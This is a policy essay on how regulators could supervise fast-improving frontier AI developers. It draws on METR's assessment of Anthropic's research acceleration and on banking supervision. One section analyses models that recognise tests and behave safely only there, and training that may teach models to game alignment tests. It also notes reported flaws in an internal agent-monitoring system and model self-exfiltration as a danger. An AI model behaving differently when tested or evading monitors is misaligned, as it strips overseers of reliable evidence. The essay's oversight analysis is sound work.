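METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence about the current pace. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

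Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

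If growth of the ability in the example sped up by the same factors, the ability would grow 15-fold between yearly examinations at the low end of METR's range and 512-fold at the high end. A supervisor planning an examination schedule would have to prepare for the high end.

The assessment is good evidence that one developer's models are improving faster on tasks with clear answers, but much weaker evidence about open-ended work. METR did not find that AI was improving itself without human involvement.

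Readers also have to take a lot on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. A supervisor with a legal right of access would see whatever METR saw, so the redactions matter less for supervision than for anyone trying to check the supervisor's judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

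Even before METR published its review, the public knew less than Anthropic did about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

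Unreleased models were important to the finding. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. A supervisor that examined models only at release could make the same mistake. Even with inside access, METR needed eleven weeks, long enough for an ability that doubles every two months to grow 2.4-fold.

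### Who can examine a frontier developer

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In 2014 the smallest team the Fed assigned to any of the largest banks had more than twice as many people.

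Public evaluators have more staff in total but less access to any one company. The European AI Office had roughly 125 people in 2025, which would have been about 12 per company if they had all worked only on supervising ten frontier developers. The British institute has no legal right of access. Both bodies draw on the same small pool of experts, since METR partners with the British institute and gives the European office technical help.

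The same developer can give the same evaluator very different levels of access, so knowing that a review took place doesn't tell readers how much the evaluator saw. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on October 20, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The assessment based on eleven weeks of internal data appeared 16 days later.

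Good access is also of little use to people who don't know what to look for. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of other evidence that had appeared since. An official with no experience of such surveys could have missed these problems and accepted the argument.

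Governments would struggle to keep people who can assess frontier AI developers, given what those developers pay. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic had a job offer from the company and turned it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict of interest review the person's work.

### Models that react to a test

Research in 2025 and 2026 found that frontier models, unlike a bank's loans, can sometimes recognise a test and act differently in it. This makes test scores a poor basis for legal requirements, and the effect can be large. Suppose a model behaves safely in every test that it recognises:

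> Measured score = share of tests recognised + (share not recognised × true rate of safe behaviour)

If the model behaves safely only half the time in real use and recognises none of the tests, it scores 0.50. If it recognises half of them and behaves safely on those, it scores 0.75, which meets Mehta's minimum for the top tier. At 80% it scores 0.90. Its behaviour towards real users is the same in all three cases. More capable models will probably recognise more tests, so scores could improve while the danger grows. Running the same tests more often would make the scores more precise but would not remove this bias.

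Tests of dangerous ability are less misleading, at least when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the skill to do it, whereas a model that fails may have the skill without showing it. A rule that tightens safeguards after a success is therefore still sound, unlike one that relaxes them after a failure. In tests of safe behaviour, a bad result is more trustworthy than a good one.

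Training can distort scores too. Developers publish results on tests of alignment, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to game the tests. Supervisors could rely more on records of real use, where the model has no test to recognise. Those records arrive too late if the first serious failure is irreversible, so a supervisor would want them from a period of restricted internal use, before the model has many permissions.

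### What finance did when products outran supervisors

Bank regulators have usually rewritten their rules after new products caused losses, and have taken years to do it. The Basel Committee finished its main response to the 2008 crisis in December 2017, and the floor it set on banks' own risk estimates takes full effect only in January 2028. An AI capability that doubled every four months would double about 30 times between those two dates.

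Mehta treats Basel's repeated revisions as a good precedent. The form developers use to report dangers would be reviewed at least once a year, with a faster route for unlisted dangers, such as a model copying itself out of a company. Most of the useful changes would probably come through the faster route.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech the Fed published on May 1, 2026, that AI's rapid evolution "reinforces the need for adaptable supervisory guidance and expectations" (Bowman 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*). She was discussing banks' use of AI rather than the oversight of developers. She wanted supervisors to follow new developments, coordinate across government and review their approach regularly with help from industry. She used Mythos, which finds security weaknesses in software, as her main example of how quickly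 capabilities can change.

Bowman also described a case in which AI had changed faster than the guidance. In April the Fed, OCC and FDIC clarified that their guidance on the models banks use does not cover generative AI or AI agents. She said supervisors had gradually stretched the earlier version beyond its original purpose. She expects banks' other risk-management practices to cover the newer systems for now. The agencies acted without waiting for Congress and avoided applying unsuitable guidance to AI agents, but the fastest-changing systems now have the least specific guidance. An international report on good practice, which Bowman had promised in the speech, was out for consultation by early July, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (2026).

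### Continuous data and AI tools

Continuous access to data would let a supervisor learn of changes at a developer sooner. FINRA already collects automated records of securities trades and uses software to search them for manipulation. A developer could send its supervisor test scores, computing use, alerts from its internal monitoring and the date staff could first use each new model. Brinsa considers that date one of the most useful in METR's assessment, because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

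This would need a legal right to the data, standard formats, enough examiners to follow up on anything odd, and monitoring that works. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used up to July 21 to watch its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. A supervisor would therefore have to test the monitoring system by attacking it from time to time, as well as read its output.

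AI tools would let a small team read far more than it could without them. METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. That may be fine for a voluntary study, but a permanent supervisor should not depend on a developer's model to look for that developer's mistakes. It would need its own computing power, models from several companies, and regular tests of whether the tools catch planted errors.

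Examiners who read faster may not reach judgements much faster. Brinsa recounts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast. Similarly, examiners who could summarise a thousand documents in an hour might still need weeks to decide whether a safeguard was good enough.

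### Acting on forecasts

A supervisor could also act on the ability it expects a model to have, as Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research allows. Suppose new safeguards take six months to build, and officials want them ready by the time a dangerous ability reaches a set limit. Work has to start when the ability is at 35% of the limit if it doubles every four months, or at 12.5% if it doubles every two months.

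Officials would need an agreed measure of the ability and a reasonable forecast of its growth. Even well-informed forecasts can be too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Planning for the fastest plausible growth, as Mehta does with uncertain risk scores, would be safer, though some developers would then build safeguards earlier than necessary.

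Someone other than the developer should also decide when a forecast has met the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, while the company was telling investors only that it might do so imminently. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) The two accounts differed by only days, but if a law required developers to act once they met a threshold, even a delay that short could be worth a lot of money to them.

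### Evaluators that developers pay

Private evaluators could supply experts sooner than a government could hire them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests can go wrong, own no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer would fail that last condition. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and the supervisor could assign the evaluators. Evaluators may also depend on developers for access. METR took no payment from Anthropic, yet it notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A legal right to enter would help protect evaluators, as would requiring a public official, rather than the developer, to approve redactions.

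### Slowing developers to the supervisor's pace

Developers could slow down if supervisors cannot keep up. According to Cotra, by late September OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, and several researchers and industry leaders wanted slower development.

How much developers would have to slow down depends on how often the supervisor can examine them. Suppose officials want an AI ability to double no more than once between examinations. With yearly examinations, developers would have to cut their pace to a third if the ability now doubles every four months, or to a sixth if it doubles every two. With an examination every four months, they would not have to slow down if the ability doubles every four months, and would have to halve their pace if it doubles every two. Hiring more examiners to make examinations more frequent would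 therefore burden the public much less than relying on a slowdown alone.

A slowdown would also have to cover all the leading developers, including foreign ones, and someone would have to verify it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Cotra thinks the deeper problem is that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Extra time would help only if people used it to develop better measurements.

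### Whether speed favours discretion or defeats it

Wills sees fast change as a reason to prefer supervisors to detailed rules, and simple arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a rule takes two years to change and an examiner can issue an order in two weeks. An AI ability that doubles every two months would grow about 4,000-fold before the new rule took effect, but only about 17% before the order did.

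However, the two weeks start only once the examiner understands the problem, and METR's experience suggests that this can take months. Discretion lets examiners act faster once they understand a problem, but it doesn't help them understand it sooner. For this reason, some people, including Barnard, expect very rapid progress to outpace supervisors as well as rules. Cotra calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, although Anthropic redacted the details.

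The pessimists are probably right about any supervisor that can act only after it finds a danger. Their case is weaker against a rule requiring developers to get permission before they first use a new model internally. Under that rule, a slow examination would delay the developer instead of leaving the public exposed, and developers could not get far ahead of the examiners without breaking the law. The rule would still fail if examiners relied on tests that the models recognised as tests, or if they approved models they did not understand to clear a backlog.
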